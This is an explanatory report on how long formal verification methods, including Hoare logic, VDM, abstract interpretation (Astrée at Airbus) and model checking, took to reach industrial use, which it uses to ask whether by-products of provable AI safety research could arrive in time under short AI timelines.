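# How long formal methods take to reach industry, and whether provable AI safety research could pay off in time

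## How is the delay between a formal method and its industrial use measured?

A formal method is a mathematically based technique for specifying a computer system or proving properties of it. Bjørner and Havelund (2014), in *40 Years of Formal Methods*, call a method formal only if mathematics can explain all its techniques and tools. A specification language, for example, must have a formal syntax, a formal semantics (an exact account of what each expression means) and a system of proof rules. Some formal methods, such as the Vienna Development Method (VDM) and the Z notation, focus on writing specifications, while others, such as abstract interpretation, model checking and theorem proving, focus on analysis. Researchers laid most of the foundations in the 1960s and 1970s, and engineers now apply some of the results to aircraft software and computer chips.

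A specification states precisely what a system must or must not do, and a proof about a program is always a proof against a specification. Suppose a function takes a whole number x and returns its absolute value y, and the specification requires that y is never negative. The computer stores each number in 32 bits, which gives a range from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. For a negative x the function returns −x, which works for every negative number except the lowest, because its positive counterpart is outside the range. On most machines the result wraps round to the same negative number, which breaks the specification. Only one input in about 4.3 billion causes this error, so a tester who tries a million random inputs has roughly a one in 4,300 chance of finding it.

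Trying to prove the property immediately reveals the problem. If x is zero or positive, y equals x and is not negative. If x is negative, y equals −x, which is positive as long as −x fits in the range, but for the lowest number it does not. The programmer can repair the function or add the condition that x must be greater than −2,147,483,648. With that condition, the proof covers every remaining input without running the program. A computer could test all 4.3 billion inputs of this function in a few seconds, but a function of two such numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and testing a billion of them per second would take more than 580 years.

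The standard notation for such claims derives from *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), in which the British computer scientist Tony Hoare proposed axioms and rules of inference for proving properties of programs. In its usual modern form, {P} S {Q} means that if condition P holds before program S runs, and S finishes, then condition Q holds afterwards. The repaired example is written {x > −2³¹} y := |x| {y ≥ 0}. Programmers call the conditions in braces assertions. This specification is weak, since a function that always returned zero would also satisfy it, and a careful author would add that y equals either x or −x. No proof protects against a mistake in the specification itself, as Hoare conceded in *Retrospective* (2009).

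Proofs about real programs are long, and people make mistakes in them. A proof assistant, such as Coq or Isabelle/HOL, is a program in which people or AI systems write proofs that the computer checks step by step. Other tools analyse the text of a program automatically and need no hand-written proof. The important property for these tools is soundness, which means that the analysis never misses an error of the kind it claims to exclude. A sound analyser for arithmetic overflow has to raise an alarm about the original absolute-value function. It may also raise alarms about correct code, and engineers must sort the false alarms from the real ones. A tool that gives up soundness can save them much of that work, but a program that raises no alarms may still contain the errors the tool looks for.

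Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, recalled why researchers in the 1970s hoped that important software would come with a proof. Professionally written programs reached customers with between one and ten errors per thousand lines, and any one error could have spectacular effects, so unreliability seemed likely to severely limit the size of software. Edsger Dijkstra had pointed out that tests can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, and part of the research community turned to proof for certainty. Twenty years later, telephone exchanges ran on tens of millions of lines of code, hardly any of it proved. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie could reliably attribute several thousand deaths to dependence on computers, but only ten or so of these came from software errors. Hoare credited software's reliability mostly to management, review and testing, and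 said that theory had contributed indirectly, as the source of concepts behind good practice.

Later assessments are similar. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, a blog post that borrows Hoare's title, Regehr judged that the mainstream had not adopted correctness proofs at all, while lightweight formal methods had spread widely. The main example is static analysis, which automatically examines a program's text without running it. In 2014, Bjørner and Havelund asked whether formal methods had become an established part of the software industry and answered "basically no", with the same exception for static analysers. These tools can handle very large programs but usually cannot check whether a program meets its requirements.

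The field of formal methods missed its main goal but produced useful tools, some of them decades after the ideas behind them. Some people expect the same of provable AI safety, research aimed at mathematical proof, or proved bounds on risk, for the behaviour of AI systems. They suggest that even if nobody ever proves a general AI system safe, the work will yield something useful along the way, which can be called a fallback payoff. Its value depends on when it arrives. If timelines are short, meaning that AI able to do most human cognitive work will arrive within a few years, each payoff has a deadline after which it comes too late to reduce the risk it addresses, and a tool that needs twenty years to reach practice will miss it. The record of formal methods is the obvious evidence for how long such by-products take and what makes some of them faster than others.

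### Choosing the two dates

Measuring the delay means choosing two years, one for the method's origin and one for its industrial use, and taking the difference. For program proof, the starting year could be 1949, 1967 or 1969, a spread of twenty years. Alan Turing presented "Checking a Large Routine" in 1949, and Bowen, in slides on Hoare's career, asked whether it was the first formal methods paper. Robert Floyd's "Assigning Meanings to Programs", which Bjørner and Havelund count among the seminal papers, appeared in 1967, and Hoare's landmark article followed in 1969. For methods that a machine carries out, the starting year could also be that of the first working algorithm, because an engineer can do little with a theorem that no program implements.

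The end of the delay is harder to date. When Hoare left industry for a university post in 1968, he expected that his line of research would find no widespread industrial use until after he retired. He retired in 1999 and judged that he had been right. He then took a job at Microsoft Research and was surprised to find that Microsoft's programmers were using assertions throughout their code. They used them for testing, not for proofs. The assertions ran during overnight tests and flagged an error close to where it occurred, and the programmers removed the slower ones before delivery.

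Whether this counts as industrial use of Hoare's idea depends on the definition. If it does, the lag from the 1969 article is at most thirty years, since the practice must have begun before Hoare learned of it. The lag from Turing's paper is at most fifty years. If only proof counts, then by Regehr's account the idea had not yet reached mainstream use when he wrote.

The delay measured for VDM depends heavily on the end date chosen, even with a settled start date. Bjørner and Havelund date the method to 1974. In January 1980 six new graduates in Denmark began to develop a commercial compiler for the programming language Ada from a VDM specification, and in September 1984, after some 44 person-years of work, the US Department of Defense certified it. The lag is six years if measured to the start of the project and about ten if measured to certification. For its first ten years on the market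 the compiler needed less than one person-month of corrective maintenance a year, far below the industry average. VDM never reached routine use across the industry, judging by Bjørner and Havelund's verdict on formal methods in general. A strict reader might exclude the case altogether, because the team wrote formal specifications but made no real attempt to prove anything about them, and because Bjørner had himself helped to create VDM.

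The figures diverge partly because they cover the work of different groups. *A Conceptual Framework for Software Technology Transition* (1993), a report from the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, describes three life cycles through which a technology passes into practice: research and development, the development of new products, and adoption inside organizations. A lag measured to the first trial covers mostly research, while one measured to routine use also includes the years spent on product development and adoption.

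This report therefore measures two lags. The *lag to first industrial use* is the number of years from an idea's first publication to its first use on a real product outside the inventors' research group. The *lag to routine use* is the number of years from first publication to regular use in ordinary work across an industry or a large firm. Both start at first publication because anyone can look up that date. This tends to lengthen the lags, since a first publication may contain no algorithm and attract few readers. Where a landmark paper or a working program came much later, the lag from that later date is worth giving as well.

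The measured delay also depends on which techniques are counted. The historian Thomas Haigh observed in *Assembling A Prehistory for Formal Methods* that people stop calling a mathematically daunting technique a formal method once it becomes the basis of a common tool. In the 1960s manufacturers struggled with compilers. Theorists and toolmakers then turned the analysis of program text into standard software, and by the early 1990s writing a compiler was a routine undergraduate exercise. Relational databases and hardware description languages went from mathematical ideals to disruptive technologies within the 1970s. Hardly anyone lists these as formal methods. A sample limited to techniques that are still called formal methods will therefore omit some of the quickest successes and make formal methods look slower than applied logic as a whole. Hindley–Milner type inference, which a compiler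 uses to work out what kind of data each part of a program handles, is a borderline case, which is a good reason to include it alongside abstract interpretation, model checking and the seL4 operating-system kernel.

### The Redwine–Riddle study

*Software Technology Maturation* (Redwine and Riddle, 1985) is the best-known measurement of such delays across many technologies. It appeared when American defence officials worried that new software techniques were reaching the market too slowly for the large systems they were buying. The paper compared case histories, written by specialists, of technologies that mostly dated from the 1960s and 1970s.

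Later accounts differ on how many technologies the study covered. Locklear (2019), in *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security*, a master's thesis largely about the study, mentions 17 technologies in one place and 14 case studies in another. Pfleeger (1999), in *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering*, lists 17 entries, but three of them (software creation and evolution methodologies, software development and acquisition standards, and automated software environments) look like headings for other entries, which would leave 14. Locklear's record of how far each technology had progressed also covers 14, so the sample was probably 14.

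Redwine and Riddle compared whole fields, such as formal verification, compiler construction and knowledge-based systems, with single concepts, such as structured programming. They also included a US Air Force regulation on acquiring software, and finished products, such as the Unix operating system and the Smalltalk-80 programming environment. To compare them, they placed each on a scale of six maturation phases. The table follows the descriptions in Locklear and Pfleeger.

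| Phase | Typical work | What marks its end |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic research | Researchers investigate ideas and frame the problem | A key idea, or a clear statement of the problem |
| 2. Concept formulation | Ideas circulate informally; researchers publish solutions to parts of the problem | A paper or demonstration with a clear solution |
| 3. Development and extension | People try the technology out and generalize the approach | Usable capabilities |
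| 4. Internal enhancement and exploration | The developers apply it to real problems, stabilize it and write training material | Use outside the developers' group |
| 5. External enhancement and exploration | A broader group does the same kind of work | Substantial evidence of value and applicability |
| 6. Popularization | Vendors market supported, production-quality versions | Milestones at 40% and 70% of the community |

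Pfleeger reports that Redwine and Riddle found a technology takes about 15 to 20 years to become ready for popularization. The shortest case took 11 years, the longest 23, and the mean was 17. Once a technology had been developed, it took another 7.5 years on average to become widely available. If both averages end at the same point, more than half of the 17 years passed before there was a developed technology to spread. Locklear adds that the fourth phase, in which the developers work on their own invention, never took less than three years. In 1996 Hoare guessed, with a question mark, that industrial practice might lag some twenty years behind research, which is at the upper end of the 15-to-20-year range.

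Pfleeger counts the 23 years from concept formulation, the second phase. In her summary, Locklear counts them from basic research, although elsewhere she describes the comparison as starting at concept formulation. The period ends at the threshold of popularization, which falls between the end points of the two lags defined above. First industrial use comes at about the start of phase five, and routine use comes somewhere inside phase six. If the start dates are comparable, the mean of 17 years should therefore overstate the typical lag to first industrial use and understate the lag to routine use.

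According to Locklear, six of the fourteen technologies had reached popularization by 1985: compiler construction and the Air Force regulation in 1975, structured programming in 1976, Unix in 1982, and software engineering principles and Smalltalk-80 in 1983. Formal verification was in phase five, along with abstract data types, cost models, development methodology and a method for engineering requirements. Knowledge-based systems were in phase four. Software metrics and a Defense Department development standard had only reached phase three.

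An average of completed lags can thus rest on at most six cases, and it leaves out the eight that were still in progress. Leaving them out lowers the mean, because they include the slowest cases. Formal verification is the clearest example. In 1985 it was already 16 years past Hoare's article, close to the mean, and outside users were still gathering evidence of its value. If it had taken as long as the longest lag in the study, counted from the same article, it would have reached the threshold of popularization in 1992. Hoare in 1996 and Bjørner and Havelund in 2014 both found that it had not reached that point.

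Redwine and Riddle wrote, in Locklear's paraphrase, that they had too few cases to establish how technologies normally mature, and that it would be difficult if not impossible to predict one technology's timeline from those of others. They cared more about the conditions that help or hinder a technology, and doubted that even good conditions could speed up maturation very much.

### What later researchers made of the model

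The figures became a rule of thumb despite the caution. In *The Golden Age of Software Architecture*, Shaw and Clements (2006) applied the six phases to software architecture, the study of how large programs divide into parts and how the parts connect. They dated basic research to 1985–1993, concept formulation to 1992–1996, development and extension to 1995–2000, internal exploration to 1996–2003, external exploration from 1998 and popularization from 2000. They wrote that the field had gone through all six phases "pretty much right on schedule".

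The measured delay for software architecture depends on the starting date. Counting from 1985 to 2000 gives 15 years, which is within the range of the 1985 study. Counting from concept formulation in 1992, as in Pfleeger's account of the original figures, gives eight years, less than the study's shortest case. Shaw and Clements also leave out foundational work from the 1960s and 1970s. They credit David Parnas with observing in 1974 that a software system has many structures that serve different purposes, an idea that became central to the field. Counting from then gives 26 years, more than the study's longest case. Shaw and Clements acknowledged that the path was less linear than the model suggests, that different parts of a field move at different speeds, and that publication dates trail the work by varying amounts. By their dates, for example, developers were still in phase four three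 years after popularization had begun.

Other researchers have used the phases mainly to judge how far a field has progressed. Locklear found studies that applied them to robotics software, self-adaptive systems, systems of systems and software project management, and she applied them herself to software security. The robotics study found a progression of about twenty years. As in Shaw and Clements's work, the person assigning the dates already knows the expected answer, and the boundaries between phases are vague enough that the dates can be chosen to fit it.

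Michael Saboe made a more basic criticism of the 1985 model in *Software Technology Transition Model Dynamical System Model*, saying he could find nothing in the literature to show that it was useful for analysis or prediction. He was working for the US Army on how to tell when a technology would be ready for a procurement programme, and he noted that a keynote speaker at the main software engineering conference in 2000 still relied on the model. Saboe had a motive for finding fault, since he was proposing his own mathematical model, but Redwine and Riddle had already conceded the point about prediction.

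Pfleeger objected to the loose use of the word "technology". A regulation, a programming concept and an operating system spread differently, and she wanted future studies to compare like with like. She also questioned the milestones at 40% and 70% of the community, because the result depends on who is counted as part of it. Many techniques suit only some developers, so a method for safety-critical software might reach nearly everyone who builds aircraft controls and still count as a failure among programmers at large. Pfleeger therefore preferred to measure spread within the audience a technology suits, though she admitted that this audience is often hard to identify. Both milestones are also demanding, since innovators and early adopters make up only 16% of the audience in Everett Rogers's standard division of adopters, which she reproduces. The 40% mark falls well into the "early majority",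 who wait until a technology has worked for others, and the 70% mark falls among the sceptical "late majority".

Her account also casts doubt on the assumption, built into the order of the phases, that evidence of value comes before wide use. Companies took up the Capability Maturity Model, a scheme for grading how well an organization develops software, before anyone had begun to measure its effects. The British Ministry of Defence insisted on formal methods for safety-critical systems when there was little evidence about their benefits. Such a requirement can produce an early date of first industrial use for a technique that few engineers would have chosen themselves.

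## How did abstract interpretation reach Airbus flight software?

Abstract interpretation is a theory of how to analyse a program without running it. An ordinary run gives each variable one value at a time, but an abstract interpreter tracks sets of possible values, so one analysis covers every possible run. No algorithm can compute these sets exactly for all programs, so the interpreter uses larger sets that are certain to contain them, which is called over-approximation. If no value in the larger sets causes an error, no run of the program can cause it either, so the analysis is sound. Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed the theory in Grenoble in the 1970s. In 2003, an analyser based on it proved that the main flight-control program of the Airbus A340 was free of a class of errors that includes division by zero.

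### A loop analysed with intervals

The simplest useful sets are intervals. The Cousots' first report, as Giacobazzi and Ranzato (2021), in *History of Abstract Interpretation*, recount, analysed a loop equivalent to this one:

`i := 1; while i ≤ 10 do i := i + 1`

The analyser has to work out mechanically that i equals 11 when the loop ends. The program reaches the top of the loop either from the start, with i in [1,1], or from the end of the loop body, with i in [2,2] after one pass. The analyser merges the two intervals with an operation called a join, which gives the smallest interval containing both, [1,2]. The next pass gives [1,3], the one after that [1,4], and so on. Here the interval would stop growing after ten passes, but with a limit of a billion it would take a billion passes, and some loops have no limit.

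The Cousots solved this problem with *widening*, which compares two successive intervals and, if a bound is still moving, pushes it to infinity. Between [1,1] and [1,2] only the upper bound moves, so the widened interval is [1,+∞). The analyser then makes one more pass to check that this interval is large enough. The values that satisfy the test i ≤ 10 are [1,10], and adding one gives [2,11]. The interval [1,+∞) contains these values and the starting value, so the analyser now has a loop invariant, a statement that holds every time the program reaches the top of the loop. When the loop ends, the test has failed, so i must be greater than 10, which gives a correct but imprecise exit interval of [11,+∞).

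The confirming pass can also improve the result. Joining [1,1] with [2,11] gives [1,11], a much tighter invariant than [1,+∞). The only value in it that fails the test is 11, so i = 11. Such passes can also go on for a very long time, so a second operation, *narrowing*, forces them to stop. For intervals, the usual narrowing replaces only infinite bounds, which is enough here.

Suppose the program's next line reads element i of an array indexed from 0 to 11. With the exit interval [11,+∞), a sound analyser has to warn that the program may read beyond the end of the array, although this can never happen. Narrowing removes this false alarm, but it cannot remove all false alarms. *Avionic Software Verification by Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot, 2007) gives the example of a program that sets either X = 0 and Y = 1, or X = 1 and Y = 0, and then divides by X − Y. The difference is always 1 or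 −1, but intervals cannot express the connection between X and Y. They record only that each variable lies in [0,1], so X − Y lies in [−1,1], which contains zero, and the analyser warns of a division by zero. Avoiding the alarm requires either a later join or a different way of describing sets of values, called an abstract domain. Much of the later research went into finding better abstract domains.

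### From Grenoble to Ariane 5

In the summer of 1973 Radhia Cousot, then Radhia Rezig, attended a summer school where Edsger Dijkstra proved programs correct by inventing invariants. Patrick Cousot writes in *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation* that she had the idea of calculating them instead. The first report on abstract interpretation, dated 23 September 1975, already contained the join, widening and a proof that the method is sound. It was about 125 pages long and in French, and in his words it had "no impact at all". By November 2022 Google Scholar listed six citations of it, two by the Cousots. They presented a paper in English in Paris in April 1976. Their January 1977 paper at POPL, a leading conference on programming languages, also introduced narrowing and is the standard reference.

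The theory spread slowly for the next two decades. Giacobazzi and Ranzato explain that compiler writers already had efficient algorithms for the analyses they needed, and that researchers in functional programming relied on types. The theory did best among users of logic programming languages such as Prolog, who had few alternatives. In one early industrial use of the theory, the French company Alsys, led by Jean Ichbiah, built interval analysis into its AdaWorld compiler for the IBM PC between 1980 and 1987.

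On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 40 seconds into its flight. Its developers had reused 16-bit code from Ariane 4, and a number overflowed. Interval analysis is well suited to finding such errors. The French research institute INRIA set up a team to explain the failure. One member, Alain Deutsch, had written his doctoral thesis on abstract interpretation under Patrick Cousot. With IABC, his prototype analyser for Ada programs, Deutsch showed that abstract interpretation could handle safety-critical software of industrial size. INRIA, the space agency CNES and the manufacturer Aerospatiale then pushed for a company to turn the prototype into a product. Deutsch and Daniel Pilaud founded PolySpace Technologies in Grenoble in 1999, and the American firm MathWorks bought it in 2007.

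The accident therefore created demand for a technique that was already 21 years old. A company formed only three years after the explosion, partly because a prototype existed and someone who understood it was available.

### Astrée

In 2001 Airbus was planning a very large aircraft, the A380, with far more software than its predecessors. *ASTRÉE*, a set of lecture slides by Mauborgne, a member of the development team, describes what the company needed. The cost of testing was growing too fast. Bug-finding tools were of little use on software that had very few bugs. Theorem provers could not handle floating-point numbers, the computer's approximation of real numbers, and required highly educated users. Airbus also had no formal specifications to prove the software against, and its engineers could not investigate large numbers of false alarms.

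Airbus was already working with PolySpace, academic groups and the German company AbsInt in Daedalus, a European research project that ran from October 2000 to September 2002. During the project, Patrick Cousot claimed that abstract interpretation would allow a more precise and efficient analyser if the analyser specialized in one class of programs. The Cousots and their colleagues in Paris started to write one from scratch. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* dates the start to November 2001, while Mauborgne puts the informal start a month later.

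Astrée checks C programs for run-time errors, such as division by zero, arithmetic overflow and access beyond the end of an array. Targeting these errors avoided the problem of missing specifications, because the rules of C and Airbus's own programming guidelines already define what counts as an error. However, the proof covers only these errors.

In June 2002 the team first proved a 10,000-line sample of avionics code free of run-time errors. In November 2003 it did the same for the complete A340 program, which had 132,000 lines and about 10,000 global variables. Astrée analysed the program in 80 minutes on an ordinary PC, using 300 megabytes of memory and raising no alarms. Cousot later gave a time of 40 minutes and compared the result with that of an unnamed commercial analyser, which took three and a half days and raised 4,200 alarms. If Astrée's proof is right, all the alarms that concerned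 the same kinds of error were false. Checking all 4,200 at ten minutes each would have taken an engineer 700 hours.

In January 2004 the team began to adapt Astrée to the A380, whose software was still in development. The analysis reached zero alarms in November, and Airbus began using it operationally at the end of the year, a few months before the aircraft's maiden flight on 27 April 2005. Mauborgne reports that the program had 700,000 lines and took six hours to analyze. By late 2007 the program had grown to a million lines, and the analysis took 34 hours and 8 gigabytes of memory.

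### What was missing in 1977

The general theory was complete enough by 1977, but intervals alone would have produced far too many false alarms on flight-control code. The abstract domains that removed those false alarms came later, some during the project.

Floating-point arithmetic was one obstacle, because computers round the result of each operation. In one of École Normale Supérieure's examples, a program takes a number x of about 10³⁸, computes x + 10²¹ and x − 10²¹, and subtracts the second from the first. The answer should be 2 × 10²¹, but the program prints zero because 10²¹ is too small to change x. In another, the program prints 134,217,728 where ordinary algebra gives 2. *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation* (Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues, 2015) explains that a sound analyser has to assume the worst rounding at every step. It also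 has to allow for rounding in its own calculations.

Small rounding errors add up over a flight. For example, adding 0.1 a billion times gives about 99,999,998.7 instead of 100,000,000. With no limit on the number of additions, the analyser could not bound the total error. But the flight-control program runs one main loop at every clock tick, and flight time is limited. Airbus's engineers entered a maximum of 3,600,000 ticks, which is ten hours at one tick every 10 milliseconds. Astrée has a domain that relates the size of each variable to the number of ticks so far, so the maximum number of ticks gives a finite bound.

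Relational domains describe connections between variables. In 1978, Patrick Cousot and Nicolas Halbwachs published one called convex polyhedra, which can express any linear inequality, such as ax + by ≤ k, but the computation it needs rises steeply with the number of variables. Antoine Miné, a member of the Astrée team, developed octagons, a domain that needs less computation but allows only inequalities of the form ±x ± y ≤ c. Even octagons need computation that grows faster than the square of the number of variables, and the square of 10,000 is 100 million. Astrée therefore sorts the variables into small groups and looks for these inequalities only within each group.

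Digital filters needed their own domain. A filter smooths a signal by combining new inputs with its own earlier outputs. In an example from the project page, each output is 1.5 times the previous output, minus 0.7 times the one before that, plus a contribution from the inputs. Suppose both earlier outputs lie between −M and M. Using intervals, the analyser can only conclude that the next output may be as large as 1.5M + 0.7M = 2.2M. The bound more than doubles at every step, and the analyser soon warns of an overflow.

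The real outputs stay small because consecutive outputs depend on each other. If x is the latest output and y the one before it, then in exact arithmetic and without new input, each step of the filter multiplies the quantity x² − 1.5xy + 0.7y² by 0.7. The pairs (x, y) for which this quantity is below a given constant form an ellipse. If the ellipse is large enough, the pairs stay inside it even with new inputs and rounding errors. Jérôme Feret, another team member, built a domain that finds such ellipses. With it, Astrée proves that the output in the example stays between −1327.05 and 1327.05.

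With a technique called trace partitioning, the analyser postpones the join and follows the two branches separately until after the division by X − Y. X − Y is −1 in one branch and 1 in the other, so the analyser raises no alarm. The number of separate cases can double with every branch, so the technique takes too much computation to use everywhere. A related domain uses decision trees to handle programs that store the result of a test, such as whether X is zero, and check it much later before dividing by X.

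The invariant Astrée found for the main loop of the A340 program fills a 4.5-megabyte text file. According to Cousot, it contains 9,600 ordinary intervals, 25,400 statements about the clock, some 38,300 octagon inequalities and 60 ellipses. It also has more than 16,000 numerical constants, of which only 550 appear in the program. Nobody could have written such an invariant by hand, as Dijkstra's method would have required.

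### Why specialization removed the false alarms

No analyser can be both sound and free of false alarms on all programs. École Normale Supérieure estimates that general-purpose analysers typically raise false alarms on 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations. Even a 1% rate would produce 1,000 false alarms in a program with 100,000 operations. The Astrée team, however, needed precision only on one family of programs, which happened to be unusually regular. Airbus generates most of this code automatically from diagrams, using a small library of components. If the analyser handles one component badly, it raises alarms wherever that component occurs, and a single new abstract domain can remove them all. The programs also avoid recursion and dynamic memory allocation, which are hard to analyse.

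Two Airbus engineers, Souyris and Delmas, tested whether people outside the research team could get the same results. *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* reports on a control program of about 200,000 lines. Each analysis took six hours, and the first raised 467 alarms. Their companion paper, *Astrée*, traces some of these to a component whose output range the analyser overestimated by a factor of 200 or more. None of the available settings helped. The Astrée team found that the analyser was widening too often in this component and supplied a new option, which brought the total down to 327. The engineers then set Astrée to analyse an interpolation function separately for each position in its table, and 11 alarms remained.

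At least two of the 11 alarms pointed to real defects in the code. In one, the program checked that two inputs were large enough, then read them again to divide by their sum, so both could have dropped to zero in between. In the other, a constant was too large for its type, which most compilers would have tolerated. The engineers eventually reached zero alarms. They concluded that non-experts could use the tool if they understood its principles.

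The experiment also showed a drawback of specialization. Any change to a program might introduce code that Astrée handled badly, and then only Astrée's developers could help. Delmas and Souyris wrote that such a tool "requires a one-to-one customer-supplier relationship". A product that needs this much support spreads slowly. Twelve years after the A340 proof, Miné and Delmas were still adapting the approach to concurrent avionics software, in which several tasks run at once (*Towards an Industrial Use of Sound Static Analysis*, 2015).

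### From prototype to ordinary tool

Airbus maintains its aircraft for more than 20 years and could not depend on a university prototype for that long. In 2007 its engineers were still waiting for an industrial version of Astrée before handing it to the teams that develop flight software. In 2008 the researchers decided to sell the rights to AbsInt, a company founded by computer scientists from Saarland University. AbsInt began selling Astrée in 2009.

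Accounts of when Airbus adopted Astrée differ. AbsInt's product page, *Fast and sound static analysis*, dates Airbus's use of it in development to 2003. But *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, a 2009 paper by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues at Airbus, listed proving the absence of run-time errors, as Astrée does, among the techniques Airbus was still validating for future use. Two other AbsInt tools based on abstract interpretation were already part of Airbus's approved development process: aiT, which computes an upper limit on a program's running time, and Stackanalyzer, which does the same for its stack memory.

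Nine years later, *Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, 2018) reported that Airbus had introduced formal techniques "here and there", with limited effect on efficiency. Engineers spent much of their time preparing inputs, because designs were informal and the tools did not work together. Airbus was now deploying a new process on all new avionics software projects, with Astrée as one of its standard checks.

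Astrée is now also used outside aviation. In 2018 Bosch bought a worldwide licence after a pilot project in its steering division. AbsInt also lists as customers Framatome, which uses Astrée to check control software for nuclear reactors; MTU, which makes emergency generators for power plants; and ebm-papst, which makes fans. This is the vendor's own list, and it does not show how heavily each customer uses the tool. The 2025 version, described in AbsInt's *Astrée and RuleChecker release 25.04*, made the octagon analysis more precise in loops, and the product now covers C++ as well as C. In April 2026 a French competitor, TrustInSoft (2026), released a version of its own sound analyser that uses AI to generate the test drivers and stand-in functions an analysis needs. Facebook engineers routinely run two tools from 2015–17, Infer and Zoncolan, on millions of lines of code, and Giacobazzi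 and Ranzato count both as full applications of abstract interpretation.

### The two lags

The table gives the number of years to each step, counted from the 1975 report and from the better-known paper of 1977.

| Step | Year | Years from 1975 | Years from 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval analysis in the Alsys compiler | 1980–87 | 5–12 | 3–10 |
| IABC and the Ariane 5 investigation | 1996 | 21 | 19 |
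| Founding of PolySpace | 1999 | 24 | 22 |
| Astrée's proof for the A340 | 2003 | 28 | 26 |
| Airbus's operational use for the A380 | 2004 | 29 | 27 |
| Sale of Astrée by AbsInt | 2009 | 34 | 32 |
| Deployment on all new Airbus avionics projects | 2018 | 43 | 41 |

The Alsys compiler counts as industrial use by the definition used here, so the lag to first use is at most 12 years. But the compiler contained only the simplest form of the analysis. The best-documented date for a proof that a complete industrial program has no run-time errors is the end of 2004, which gives a lag of 29 years. The A340 proof came a year earlier, but the inventors' own group produced it. PolySpace probably had customers before then, so the true figure may be closer to 24 years.

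Abstract interpretation took between 34 and 43 years to reach routine use. The lag is 34 years if Airbus's regular use of aiT and Stackanalyzer by 2009 counts as routine, and 43 if routine use requires a company-wide process that includes Astrée. Judged by Facebook's tools, the lag is 40 to 42 years. All of these are longer than the 23 years taken by the slowest technology in Redwine and Riddle's study.

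Very little of this time went into building the analyser. According to Giacobazzi and Ranzato, about ten people went from no code to the first Airbus results in two years, drawing on 25 years of earlier theory. Airbus then took another 15 years to make the tool a standard part of its work.

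## How did model checking reach chip design?

Model checking automatically determines whether a system with finitely many states meets a specification. An engineer describes the system and writes each requirement in temporal logic, a notation for how things change over time. A program then searches every state the system can reach. If a requirement fails, the program prints a counterexample, a run of the system that violates the requirement. Researchers in the United States and France invented the method independently around 1981. By 1990 a model checker had found an error in an Intel processor design that 13 months of simulation had missed.

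### Temporal logic

Hoare's notation suits a program that computes a result and stops. A processor or a telephone exchange should keep running. Its parts also work at the same time, so errors can depend on the exact order of events and be hard to reproduce in tests. In 1977 the Israeli computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed specifying such systems in temporal logic, which philosophers and linguists had developed to study arguments about time. Its two basic operators are G, "always from now on", and F, "now or at some later time".

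Suppose two devices share a bus, the wires that carry data between parts of a computer, and a circuit called an arbiter decides which device may use it. Two obvious requirements are:

- G ¬(use₁ ∧ use₂): the devices never use the bus at the same time.
- G (wait₁ → F use₁): whenever device 1 is waiting for the bus, it eventually gets it.

In their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) call a requirement that nothing bad happens a safety property and a requirement that something good happens a liveness property. A test can expose a breach of a safety property such as mutual exclusion, because the breach occurs at a definite moment. Liveness properties are harder to test, since no finite test can prove that device 1 will never get the bus when the grant might still come.

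A variant called CTL adds the operators A, "in every possible future", and E, "in some possible future". The CTL formula AG EF start means the system can always return to its starting state, a property that G and F alone cannot express.

Pnueli still constructed his proofs by hand. His 1977 paper included a theorem that a machine could decide whether a temporal logic formula holds for any given finite-state system. Edmund Clarke, one of the inventors of model checking, later asked whether Pnueli deserved the credit for inventing it. But Pnueli gave no efficient algorithm.

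### Marking the states

Grumberg and Veith's *25 Years of Model Checking* (2008), a collection of recollections and papers by people in the field, includes Clarke's account of how he found a model-checking algorithm. In January 1981 he was trying to understand a paper on temporal logic by drawing small state diagrams and working out which formulas were true of them. His first guess was often wrong, so he looked for a way to automate the work. He realized that engineers already described many communication protocols as state machines, and that the same algorithm could check those. His student Allen Emerson saw how to extend it to the whole logic, and they presented it that May. Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in Grenoble issued a report on essentially the same method in June 1981 and published it at a conference in April 1982.

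The arbiter is small enough to check by hand. Each device is idle (I), waiting (W) or using the bus (U), so WU means that device 1 is waiting while device 2 uses the bus. One thing happens at each step: an idle device requests the bus, the arbiter grants a free bus to a waiting device, or a device finishes and becomes idle. If both devices are waiting, the arbiter may grant the bus to either.

| State | Possible next states |
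|---|---|
| II | WI, IW |
| WI | UI, WW |
| IW | IU, WW |
| WW | UW, WU |
| UI | II, UW |
| IU | II, WU |
| UW | IW |
| WU | WI |

Starting from II, the checker reaches these eight states and never reaches UU, so mutual exclusion holds.

For the liveness property, the checker marks the states from which device 1 is certain to get the bus. It begins with UI and UW, where device 1 already has it. It then marks any state whose next states are all marked, and repeats this until nothing changes. Here the first pass marks no new states. WI can lead to WW, WW to WU, and WU back to WI, so none of the three is ever marked. Device 1 is waiting in all of them, so the property fails. The counterexample is the loop WI, WW, WU, WI, in which device 2 repeatedly takes the bus.

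An engineer might respond by giving device 1 priority, which removes the step from WW to WU. The checker now marks WW on the first pass, WI on the second and WU on the third. These are all the states in which device 1 waits, so the property holds. But the same check for device 2 now fails, because the system can repeat the loop IW, WW, UW, IW forever. A fair arbiter has to store which device had the bus last, which takes one more bit of memory.

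With model checking, an engineer writes no proof and can check one property at a time, long before the design is complete. Clarke thought it impossible to overestimate the importance of counterexamples and wrote that some people use model checking just to get them. The earliest model checkers did not produce them, and his student Michael Browne added the feature in 1984.

### State explosion

Each extra bit doubles the number of possible states, so a circuit with n one-bit registers can have up to 2ⁿ states. This growth is called state explosion. Twenty registers allow about a million states, and *Computer-aided verification* (Clarke and Kurshan, 1996) gives the example of a program that stores 250 bits, which allows about 1.8 × 10⁷⁵. EMC, a checker that Clarke wrote in 1982, could handle up to about 100,000 states, which corresponds to about 17 registers. At 100 states per second, checking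 that many took about 17 minutes. EMC found previously unknown errors in several published circuits, including a queue from a textbook on chip design, but it could not check a commercial processor.

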